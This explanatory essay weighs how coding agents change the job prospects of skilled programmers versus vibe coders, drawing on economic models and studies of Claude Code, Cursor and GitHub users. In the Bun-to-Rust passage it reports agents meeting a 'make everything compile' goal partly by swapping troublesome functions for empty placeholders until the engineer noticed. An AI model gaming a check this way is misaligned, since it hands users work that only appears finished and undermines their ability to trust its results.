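# Will skilled programmers or vibe coders be more employable as coding agents improve?

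## What separates a skilled programmer from a vibe coder, and what is employability?

A computer program is a set of instructions in a formal language such as Python or Rust, and for most of the history of computing people typed those instructions themselves. Editors have completed half-typed names since the 1990s, and GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, could suggest whole stretches of code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, writes and runs code, and corrects its own errors over many steps toward a goal set by a person. Agents that could work through a whole project without moment-to-moment direction arrived in 2024 and 2025, according to *Vibe Coding*, a research review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026).

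A person can now get working software without knowing how to program. This calls into question the old career advice that learning to program is a dependable way to get and keep paid work. Whether the advice still holds depends on which skilled programmer and which vibe coder we compare, and on what we mean by employable.

### Where the term "vibe coding" came from

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had led AI work at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on 2 February 2025. He described building software by talking to an AI until he could "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in with no comment. When the AI could not fix a bug, he asked for random changes until the bug went away. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects. Karpathy is an expert programmer, so the phrase at first described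 a rather playful way of working rather than a kind of person.

The post drew about 4.5 million views, Merriam-Webster listed the phrase within weeks, and Collins made it Word of the Year for 2025. By March 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, was already complaining that people applied it to all code written with AI help (quoted in Reece, 2025, *Simon Willison attempts to clarify vibe coding*). Willison proposed that if a person has reviewed, tested and understood the code, it is not vibe coding, even if an AI wrote every line. Michels and colleagues adopt this boundary.

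That left careful work with agents without a name. In *Vibe engineering*, Willison (2025) suggested the title phrase, partly as a joke, but conceded a few months later that "agentic engineering" was becoming the preferred term. People still use "vibe coding" in the loose sense, though, so anyone reading a survey or job advertisement that uses the phrase has to work out which sense the writer meant.

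### What a coding agent does in one session

Suppose a hairdresser wants a booking form on her salon's website. She opens a coding agent and types that customers should be able to pick a free slot and leave a phone number. The program wrapped around the AI model passes her request to it, along with a set of tools the model may call, such as searching files, editing a file or running a command. What follows is a loop. At each turn the model either calls a tool or replies to the user, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) puts it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the activity into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the phases running into one another. For the booking form it might go like this:

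1. The agent searches the site's files to find out how the existing pages work and whether the site already has a database.
2. It writes the form, the code that receives each booking, and a table to store the bookings in.
3. It runs the site's tests, adding new ones for the form. Say one fails, because the form sends the day before the month and the database expects the reverse.
4. The error message goes back to the model, which edits the code and runs the tests again. This can repeat many times with nobody watching.
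5. The loop ends when the model replies to the hairdresser instead of calling another tool, either to report that the form is ready or to ask her something.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes much the same sequence for a "like" button. That session also ends with the person checking the result and writing the next prompt.

The hairdresser can open the page, make a test booking and see it arrive. She is unlikely to discover that two customers who press the button in the same second will both get the slot, or that anyone who guesses the right web address can download every customer's phone number. If no test covers these faults, the loop can finish without fixing them. A programmer who read the code might catch them, though programmers miss things too.

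### Three ways of working

People now produce software in roughly three ways. They write code by hand, direct agents and then read and check the code, or direct agents without reading the code.

The comparison that matters for jobs is between two people who both direct agents, only one of whom can check the code. Early discussion tended to contrast programming by hand with vibe coding. In BLOG@CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*, the computer scientist Carlos Baquero distinguishes "Craftsmen", who program from reasoning and memory, from "Vibe Coders", who describe the problem and rely on the AI for the code. But even Baquero's craftsman gives routine work to an AI, with precise instructions, and carefully checks the results. Most programmers now use agents, use is still growing, and programmers who refuse all such help are becoming rare. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs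 of agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. It also reports that users of its agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Even that line is less clear than it was. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews all the code his agents write, even when other people will depend on it. He compares this to his time as an engineering manager. When another team handed over a service for resizing images, he read the documentation, used the service, and looked at the code only if something went wrong. The comparison still bothers him because a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code does not. He also worries that each time unreviewed code works, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't. The habit will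 probably spread as agents' time horizons lengthen. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time.

Someone watching Willison work might therefore see exactly what they would see watching the hairdresser, but only Willison can open the code and find out why when the software goes wrong. For questions about employment, it makes sense to define the two by what they can do. A skilled programmer can write, read and debug code unaided, whether or not agents do most of the typing. A vibe coder builds software by describing it and accepting the code, and could not write or check that code unaided. A skilled programmer can also choose to vibe code, as Linux creator Linus Torvalds did when he let an agent write a display tool for a hobby audio project because he knew little Python. Plenty of people fall in between, such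 as an analyst who can follow a short script but could not have written it.

### What agents do in late 2026

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to move all 535,496 lines of it to Rust, a language whose rules prevent many of the memory errors that Bun had suffered from. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says this took 11 days and cost around $165,000 at the model's public price, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were running at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he had a version of the model that was not yet on sale.

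Before having agents rewrite Bun in Rust, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate each pattern in the old language. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and he had at least two other agents look for faults in every change. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, that is, to pass the language's checks and become something a computer can run, the agents did this partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He noticed this while watching the output, and changed the reviewing agents' instructions so that they would reject such workarounds.

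Sumner does not claim to have read all million new lines in 11 days. He read a good deal of the new code beside the old, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and relied on a test suite that makes more than a million separate checks. The port still broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which his team has since fixed. One of these bugs came from a pair of commands that look nearly identical in the two languages. Rust removes the command and everything inside it from the finished version of the program, which in this case included something Bun needed.

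Willison (2026) called the port an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which seems right. An expert directed the work, so the port doesn't directly measure what a vibe coder would have managed with the same 64 agents. The job also suited agents better than building a new product would, because the old program settled what the new one should do and the tests already existed.

The other case is Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Citing the prospectus, Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter of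 2026 was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", and these figures don't measure how much useful software was produced or how much of the work Claude did. The company says its engineers increasingly direct and review code they used to write line by line. On that description, they are doing agentic engineering and are still employed.

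### Four meanings of employability

Employability can mean whether an employer will hire someone into a software job, how much the employer will pay her, or whether she will keep the job. It can also mean whether being able to build software will make her worth more in another occupation, such as accounting or biology.

There is no reason to expect one answer to all four. If agents let one engineer do the work of three, an employer might advertise fewer jobs and pay more for each, making it harder to get hired even as pay rises. It might also keep its existing staff, because they know the company's systems and dismissals are costly, so that the cuts affect only people still trying to get hired. Someone who looked only at wages would think programmers were doing well and miss that new graduates were struggling to find work.

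Getting a job and keeping it also depend on different things. Willison says he can now produce a project with a hundred recorded changes, a polished description and thorough tests in half an hour, and that from the outside it looks the same as one that someone worked hard on. A vibe coder could build a portfolio the same way, and it might well get her an interview. It would help her less when the booking system fails and her manager wants to know why.

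Under the fourth meaning, the vibe coder does not compete with programmers. An accountant who gets an agent to build a tool for matching invoices to payments brings domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem the software is supposed to solve. She may be more valuable to her firm than she was last year, even if she has no chance at a software job. Or she may find that nobody wants to maintain the tool. Willison quotes the political commentator Matthew Yglesias, who decided after five months of trying vibe coding that he would rather pay professional software companies to use AI on his behalf. That is one man's preference, but being able to build a tool does not by itself make it worth a worker's time or an employer's money.

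### Substitutes, complements and exposure

Economists say that AI substitutes for a skill when it lowers demand for people who have it, and complements the skill when it raises that demand.

The comptometer was a mechanical calculator of the early twentieth century. A trained operator pressed several keys at once and could add a column of figures faster than most people could today. BLOG@CACM notes that comptometer schools turned out more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s. Later machines substituted for that skill by doing the sums without a trained operator, and the skill is gone. Willison believes that agents have instead made his own skill more useful. He calls them "amplifiers of existing experience", meaning that people who know what they are doing get much more done with them. If employers will pay for that extra work, agents complement his skill.

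A coding agent can both substitute for and complement the same programmer. It may eliminate the value of remembering exact Rust syntax while raising the value of noticing that a function is an empty placeholder. It can be hard to tell which effect has occurred. Sumner estimates that the Bun port replaced three engineer-years of work, which suggests large-scale substitution. But he also writes that without agents the team would never have attempted the port and would have kept fixing the old bugs one at a time. By his account, no engineer lost work because of the port.

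AI exposure estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. The two measures can differ because people may take years to adopt a capable tool. Programming is likely to score high on both. But exposure doesn't show whether AI will raise or lower demand for workers. A comptometer operator facing the electronic calculator and Willison facing Claude Code would both count as highly exposed, and their scores would not show how employers' demand for them differed.

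## How does a better coding agent change what programming skill is worth?

Economists have described several ways a better tool changes the value of a skill. Some of these favour skilled programmers and some favour vibe coders, and each depends on assumptions that fit certain kinds of software work better than others.

### When the agent does the programmer's task

The simplest argument is that agents could substitute for programmers. Employers pay programmers to turn written descriptions into working code. If an agent can do this equally well for less money, including the cost of checking its work, employers have no reason to keep paying a person to do it.

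Forecasters often treat a job's exposure score as the share of the job at risk. The economist Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that this assumes automating one task doesn't change the value of the others. On that assumption, if programmers spend 60% of their time writing code and agents take over all of it, four programmers can do the work of ten. The forecast fails if the employer wants more software once it is cheaper, or if the programmers use the saved time to do the rest of the job better.

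Automation replaces workers most fully in jobs that involve little besides the automated task. Imas gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. The firm saves the workers' entire wages if they do nothing else, but it still needs them if they have 19 other tasks. So a programmer who only writes code to other people's specifications is at greater risk of being replaced than one who also works out what customers need and keeps the system running. Coding agents cost far less than $10 million to try, though, so firms may well automate programming tasks one at a time without planning to eliminate the job.

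### When cheaper software means more software

If programming gets cheaper, software should too, and customers will buy more of it. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) shows that employment rises when this elasticity is above one and falls when it is below one.

Suppose N workers each produce A units, so total output is A × N. In a competitive market, the price p settles at the labour cost of one unit, w/A, where w is the wage. Output must equal D(p), the quantity customers want at that price, so N = D(p)/A. When A rises by 1%, the price falls by 1% and customers buy ε% more, where ε is the elasticity of demand. But each unit now takes 1% less labour, so employment changes by about (ε − 1)%.

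Suppose ten programmers write 100 programs a year, and an agent doubles each one's output, halving the price of a program. If customers now want 300 programs a year, writing them takes 15 programmers. If they want 200, it still takes ten, and if they want only 140, it takes seven.

The elasticity can change as an industry matures. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment in the mills grew. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, and lower prices brought few new sales. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes some of these losses to trade but most to technology and changing demand. He argues that when a product is expensive, many people have valuable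 uses for it that they cannot afford, and as the price falls, fewer of those uses remain unmet.

Software does not seem to have reached that point. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that US software output, adjusted for price changes, has been growing by about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew more slowly, by 6.0% a year from 2022 through 2025, so the country needed more developers. These figures are not an estimate of the elasticity, because customers may be buying more software for reasons other than price, such as higher incomes. Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, which gave customers 22 years to think of new uses for software, but agents might produce a rise of that size in a small fraction of the time. Kent Beck also argues in *programming deflation* that customers who expect software to be cheaper next year have a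 reason to wait.

A more serious problem is that customers might get the extra software without hiring programmers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares the cost of buying a program with the cost of building one, which includes writing, checking, hosting and maintaining the program, moving over to it, and the expected cost of failure. A better agent may lower the cost of writing the program without lowering the other costs. But if the total falls below the price of a subscription, a firm can build the tool with its existing staff.

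The evidence on whether firms are building software instead of buying it is mixed. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with agents. Yet packaged software's share of US software investment rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025. The national accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not include a tool that an accountant built between other tasks.

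Elastic demand for software helps skilled programmers only to the extent that customers need them to build the software. If a vibe coder's product is good enough, the extra demand created by lower prices may go to her.

### When checking becomes the scarce step

Skilled programmers are more likely to get the new work if it still includes a step that only they can do well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this kind of work as a series of tasks, and defines a worker's skill as the share of the product's value that survives her task. These shares multiply, so if ten tasks each preserve 99% of the value, the finished product keeps about 90% of it. At 95% per task, it keeps about 60%. Small differences in skill can therefore produce large differences in output and pay, and an employer cannot replace one skilled worker with two less skilled ones.

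Kremer also argues that when work is done in stages, the best workers belong at the later ones, where a mistake wastes more of what others have already done. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The final review of a program before customers use it looks like a late stage of this sort.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among her tasks and does each task better the more time she gives it. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, she has more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

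In Imas's algebra, a worker who splits h hours evenly among n tasks and adds a points of quality per hour has an output of (ah/n)ⁿ. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A programmer who spends ten hours each on design, writing code, testing and review, and adds one point of quality per hour, has an output of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000. When an agent takes over writing the code, she can spend 13⅓ hours on each of the other three tasks. If the agent writes code as well as she did, output rises to about 23,700. Output stays roughly the same as before even if the agent scores only 4.2 points for its code.

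Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that exposure indices overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another like this. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that spending more time on a task improves the work. A programmer who reviews code for 13 hours instead of 10 may not find many more faults. Multiplying the scores also makes less sense for a prototype, which can be poor in several respects and still serve its purpose.

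The argument no longer holds if the agent learns to do the last human task. One reader commented on Imas's essay that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable until suddenly they weren't. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans more cautiously says only that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. The worker may be contributing more than ever, but her employer also has a better alternative to her.

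So far, the need for human effort at the later stages does appear to have limited how much software gets released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete and agents together raised the number of commits, the individual recorded changes to code, by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

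Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and a value below one means that neither is much use without the other. At 0.25, if code and human effort start with equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. Real developers would adjust their effort, though, and the estimate comes from tools available up to early 2026. An agent whose work needs less checking would let output rise further for the same human effort.

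*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the gains from automation depend on both how many tasks AI can do and how those tasks are arranged in a workflow. An agent that can write, test and correct code without stopping should save more time than one that waits for a person after every step.

### When the agent takes the easy part or the hard part

When automation leaves one step of a job as the bottleneck, the people who can do that step benefit, but if it is easy, more people can compete for the work. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding work, such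 as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson explain both cases with the same model. In it, a worker can do only tasks at or below her level of expertise, and she must do every task in her job that machines don't do. If automation removes the hardest task, less expert people can enter the job, and their arrival lowers pay. If it removes the easy tasks, the people who stay spend their time on the hard ones and produce more, but fewer people are qualified to join them.

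To test this, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations from two dates four decades apart. They scored the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to have falling wages and rising employment relative to the rest of the economy, and those that lost inexpert tasks tended to have the reverse. This is much better evidence than the two examples about clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the accounting case could also be explained by computers letting fewer clerks meet all the demand.

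If agents take over syntax and routine functions but leave people to design systems and diagnose strange faults, programming should change as accounting clerks' work did, with higher pay for fewer people. If agents also take over the diagnosis, so that people need only describe what they want and try out the result, programming should change as inventory clerks' work did. Vibe coders could then do the job, and pay would fall. Both could happen at once, with vibe coders making salon booking forms and a smaller group of better-paid programmers building bank payment systems.

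The model fits software imperfectly because employers can divide up a job. Gans discusses a hospital that, once AI reads its images, might have a senior clinician handle consultations and a specialist monitor the AI. A software firm could similarly employ several vibe coders to direct agents and one programmer to check their work. People also can't all be ranked on a single scale of expertise, since an accountant can know less about code than a programmer but more about invoices.

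### When anyone can learn the skill in a week

A skill can be essential and still earn very little. In their lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, Autor and Thompson (2024) compared crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both jobs prevent collisions, but most adults could work as crossing guards with hardly any training.

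Suppose vibe coding takes a week to learn and pays twice as much as working in a shop. Shop workers will keep learning it until competition lowers the pay so far that switching is no longer worth the trouble. As agents become easier to use, vibe coding takes less time to learn and more people can take it up. A better agent can therefore make a vibe coder more productive and help her find a job without raising her pay.

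This assumes that enough people know about the opportunity and have had time to respond. New kinds of work do pay a premium while the expertise they need is scarce, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* People who learned to use agents early may have earned such a premium, but it should not last if the skill takes only a week to learn. The argument also fails for a vibe coder who has other scarce expertise, such as a detailed knowledge of insurance rules, because her employer is paying mainly for that.

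Skilled programmers have some protection from competition because their skill takes much longer to learn than vibe coding. But employers who cannot tell them apart from vibe coders have little reason to pay them more. Kremer shows that when employers observe skill imperfectly, people invest too little in acquiring it.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how these arguments can combine. All the figures in it are invented. A project is worth V if it succeeds and costs L if it fails. A worker with success rate s produces sV − (1 − s)L on average, so the difference between two workers is:

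(s_skilled − s_vibe)(V + L)

This is the skilled worker's premium per project, meaning the most an employer would pay extra to have her do the work. How much of it she gets depends on how many other skilled programmers are available and how hard employers compete for them.

Let V be $10,000, and let L be $20,000 for software that customers rely on and zero for a throwaway prototype. A better agent raises both workers' success rates and lets each direct 50 projects a year instead of 10.

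| Project and agent | Success rates: skilled, vibe | Skilled worker's average | Vibe coder's average | Premium per project | Projects a year | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = $20,000, weaker agent | 80%, 60% | $4,000 | −$2,000 | $6,000 | 10 | $60,000 |
| L = $20,000, better agent | 95%, 90% | $8,500 | $7,000 | $1,500 | 50 | $75,000 |
| Prototype, weaker agent | 80%, 60% | $8,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | 10 | $20,000 |
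| Prototype, better agent | 95%, 90% | $9,500 | $9,000 | $500 | 50 | $25,000 |

With the weaker agent, an employer whose customers rely on the software would lose money on the vibe coder even if she worked for nothing. The better agent makes her worth hiring. It also raises the skilled worker's yearly premium by $15,000, even though her advantage on a single project falls by three quarters.

The yearly premium rises only because the number of projects grows fivefold while the gap in success rates shrinks to a quarter of its former size, from 20 percentage points to five. If each person could direct only 40 projects, the premium would stay at $60,000, and at 30 it would fall to $45,000. If agents became more reliable before people learned to run many projects at once, the premium would fall first and rise later. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) reports a similar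 pattern for inequality, which falls and then rises as a technology improves in many of the cases studied.

For prototypes, the vibe coder is worth hiring from the start, and the skilled worker's premium is only a third as large. In general, a worker's successes are worth more than her failures cost once her success rate exceeds L/(V + L), where V is the value of a success and L is the cost of a failure. This threshold is zero for prototypes, 67% when a failure costs $20,000, and 91% when a failure costs $100,000. In the last case, the vibe coder is not worth hiring even with the better agent.

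### What would stop the volume growing

Review is the most obvious limit. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, usable output is the smaller of what the agent produces and what people have time to check. A person who works 1,800 hours a year can direct 50 projects if each takes 36 hours of her time. If careful review raises that to 60 hours, she can direct only 30.

The vibe coder does not read the code, so she can still direct 50 projects. At the better agent's success rates, she would produce $350,000 a year and the skilled worker $255,000. Careful review can therefore cost more than it saves when failures are cheap enough. To produce more than the vibe coder, the skilled worker would need to direct at least 42 projects. She could do so by reading only the riskiest code, much as Willison now does, but she may then lose some of her advantage in success rate.

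Customers also have to want five times as many projects, or the price will fall. Suppose V drops to $2,000 while a failure still costs $20,000. The skilled worker's yearly premium on 50 projects falls to $55,000, less than it was with the weaker agent. The vibe coder now loses $200 per project on average, so she is unhireable again. Some evidence suggests demand may not keep up. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on the main marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not increased.

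Failed projects also take time. The vibe coder had four a year with the weaker agent and has five with the better one, because she attempts so many more projects. Someone who can read code may have to repair the failures, and will then have less time to direct projects of their own.

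## Do people who can program get better results from coding agents?

The premium a skilled programmer earns over a vibe coder depends on how much more often she succeeds with the same agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of real use so far, found that people in software jobs succeeded about five percentage points more often than people in other jobs. But plenty of people in other jobs can program, so this is not a direct comparison of programmers with non-programmers. The study also found a much larger gap between people who understood their task and people who didn't, though it is not obvious what the successful ones understood.

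### How Anthropic rated 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's researchers analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, dating from October 2025 to April 2026. They used a model to classify each session's transcript by the user's occupation and expertise and by how the session ended.

The model inferred each user's occupation from clues such as their file names, the documents they mentioned and their vocabulary. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to flag missing clauses in contracts still counted as a lawyer. The model found enough clues to assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

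The model rated expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked Claude to check, and whether she corrected Claude more than Claude corrected her. The rating applied only to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking her first question about Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she could say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticed when it mishandled an unusual case.

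A session succeeded if the user accomplished what she set out to do. A stricter measure, verified success, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user saying that she had what she wanted. Many successful sessions leave no such evidence, so a verified success rate of 30% doesn't mean Claude failed in the other 70% of sessions.

The researchers also estimated who made the decisions in each session. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. In a typical session, then, the hairdresser would decide that customers must leave a phone number, and Claude would decide how to store it. Software workers are the largest group of users, so many people who could make the execution decisions themselves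 evidently leave them to Claude.

Novices did much worse than everyone else:

| Outcome | Novices | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate upward |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate upward |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate upward |
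| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

Anthropic counted a session as troubled if the transcript contained clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. It counted a troubled session as abandoned if the session failed and ended without any code. Most of the improvement came between novices and intermediate users, who had a working knowledge of the task. Experts did only slightly better than intermediate users.

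To get these figures, the researchers compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, and month, a similar estimated value, and users who either all had software jobs or all did not. The adjustment matters because experts and novices use Claude for different work. Without it, an expert's typical prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. With similar controls, each step up the scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions and 63% more output, far less than the raw difference.

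Occupation made less difference than expertise. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. Both rates rose over the seven months, but the gap between them stayed about the same. The two groups were almost level on at least partial success, at 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers on verified success, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent. It also notes that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when it has done what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

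### Expertise in what?

Anthropic concludes that "domain expertise, and not coding proficiency, amplifies effective use of the tool". This conclusion is too strong, because the study did not measure users' coding proficiency.

The expertise rating doesn't separate knowledge of code from other knowledge. In about 56% of the sessions, the work was writing, fixing or testing code, or orchestrating other agents. A user who gives precise directions and catches Claude's mistakes in those sessions may well be able to do so because she can program. Anthropic's example of an expert request comes from someone who had a deep knowledge of the code she was working on. The accountant with her reconciliation rules and a programmer hunting for a memory error would both count as experts, so comparing experts with novices can't show whether knowledge of accounting or programming helped more.

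The comparison between occupations is better evidence that people can do well without programming, but job titles only roughly indicate who can program. A biologist who has written her own analysis scripts for ten years is still classed as a biologist. Suppose half the sessions outside software occupations come from people who can program and who succeed as often as software workers, at 34%. For the whole group to average 29%, the others must succeed 24% of the time, which makes the gap between programmers and non-programmers ten points instead of five. If three quarters can program, the rest must succeed only 14% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's novices. Nobody knows the real share, but it is probably higher among lawyers and biologists who choose to use Claude Code than in those professions generally.

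The study gives clearer evidence for the value of knowing the problem than for the value of knowing how to program. Users could get a high expertise rating without knowing any code, but they had to understand what the finished work had to do. The gap between novices and intermediates also remained among people with similar occupations, so having a software job doesn't explain it. This is good news for the accountant, who already has most of what a high rating required. A vibe coder who knows neither code nor the customer's business looks more like a novice.

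### Problems with the session data

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and will sell more of it if people who can't program believe they can use it. To its credit, it published the poor results for novices. It also checked the model's ratings against automatic logs and a strong reference model. But it had no human ratings to compare them with, because it thinks the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

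The measures of expertise and success may overlap. A user who asks Claude to run tests will look more expert, because the expertise rating partly depends on what she asks Claude to check. If the tests pass, they also provide hard evidence of success. So some of the rise in verified success could come from experts leaving better evidence. This can't easily explain the rise in the rate of at least partial success from 77% to over 90%, since that measure needs no hard evidence. However, each session's ratings all come from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than she is.

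The people in the study had also chosen to use a coding agent, which may make agents look more helpful than they are. Another Anthropic study, *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, free access to Claude Code. Over the next six months, those 400 began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but finished no more papers, whether submitted to journals or posted online. Social scientists who had adopted agents on their own did produce more research than those who had not, but that difference may have existed anyway. Six months is not long for writing a paper, though, so the trial may have missed later gains.

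Self-selection probably makes the gap between occupations look smaller than it would be for people picked at random. Most software engineers now use agents, so those in the data are fairly typical, but a sales manager who used a coding agent in late 2025 was probably more technical than her colleagues. People who repeatedly fail with a tool also tend to stop using it, so they no longer appear in new data.

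The study also did not track what happened to the software afterwards. The hairdresser's booking form would count as a verified success if the tests passed and she told Claude that it worked, even if two customers could still book the same slot. A skilled programmer's advantage may lie largely in noticing such faults, which the study could not count. Work that looks finished at the end of a session can also create more work for someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The gains in coding only partly reached the firms' output, much as Demirer and colleagues found among developers on GitHub.

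Success also depends on what a person set out to do. Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, heard a group of them agree that people who need fewer attempts with Claude Code must be better at using it. Gorman (2026) doubts this in *How Many Tries We Need Using Coding Agents...*. He had spent weekends vibe coding a tool for his design workshops and needed a great many rounds to get something he considered good enough. He contrasts the film director Ed Wood, who rarely shot a scene twice, with Stanley Kubrick, who shot scenes over and over. If programmers have higher standards for software, a measure based on each user's own goal will understate how much better their results are.

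Finally, the study covers only interactive sessions, and Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. Sumner's port of Bun suggests that experts may have a larger advantage when designing an automated process for many agents than when talking with one, but there are no comparable figures to test this.

### Experience among Cursor users

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied people who use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. His data covered 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers. Unlike Anthropic, he looked at work experience, which is easier to measure than expertise but only a rough sign of programming skill.

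In Sarkar's study, more experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. An extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a summary of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. The relationship held after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced people accepted more suggestions.

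Research on earlier tools had also found larger benefits for beginners. MIT Sloan describes field experiments at three technology companies in which an AI coding assistant raised developers' productivity. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average gain in output from such experiments at 26%, with larger gains for developers who had joined their firm recently. Those assistants answered questions in a chat or completed code as people typed. An agent needs a description of the whole job before it starts, and an experienced developer may be better at writing one. Sarkar found that people with an extra 6.6 years of experience were only 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before asking it to build anything, but people who planned first also had higher acceptance rates. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe,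 They Control* (2025) similarly describes experienced developers who plan before the agent starts work and check everything it produces.

Acceptance is an odd measure of success, however, because a vibe coder who accepts everything would get the highest possible score. In Sarkar's data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than software engineers did. They may have given it easier jobs, described what they wanted better, or been less able to see what was wrong with the code. That last explanation is harder to apply to the result for experienced developers, since one would expect them to notice more faults and reject more code. But they too may have learned to give the agent jobs that it does well.

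We can learn less about experience from Sarkar's measure of output. After Cursor made the agent its default way of generating code, organisations that already used Cursor merged 39% more changes into their shared code each week, relative to a comparison group. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), this figure comes from comparing 24 organisations with only eight others. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise significantly over the next six months, which is some reassurance about quality. However, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up only temporarily, while their code remained more complex. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, wrote that there was no single definitive measure of AI's effect on software engineering.

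### METR's trials with experienced developers

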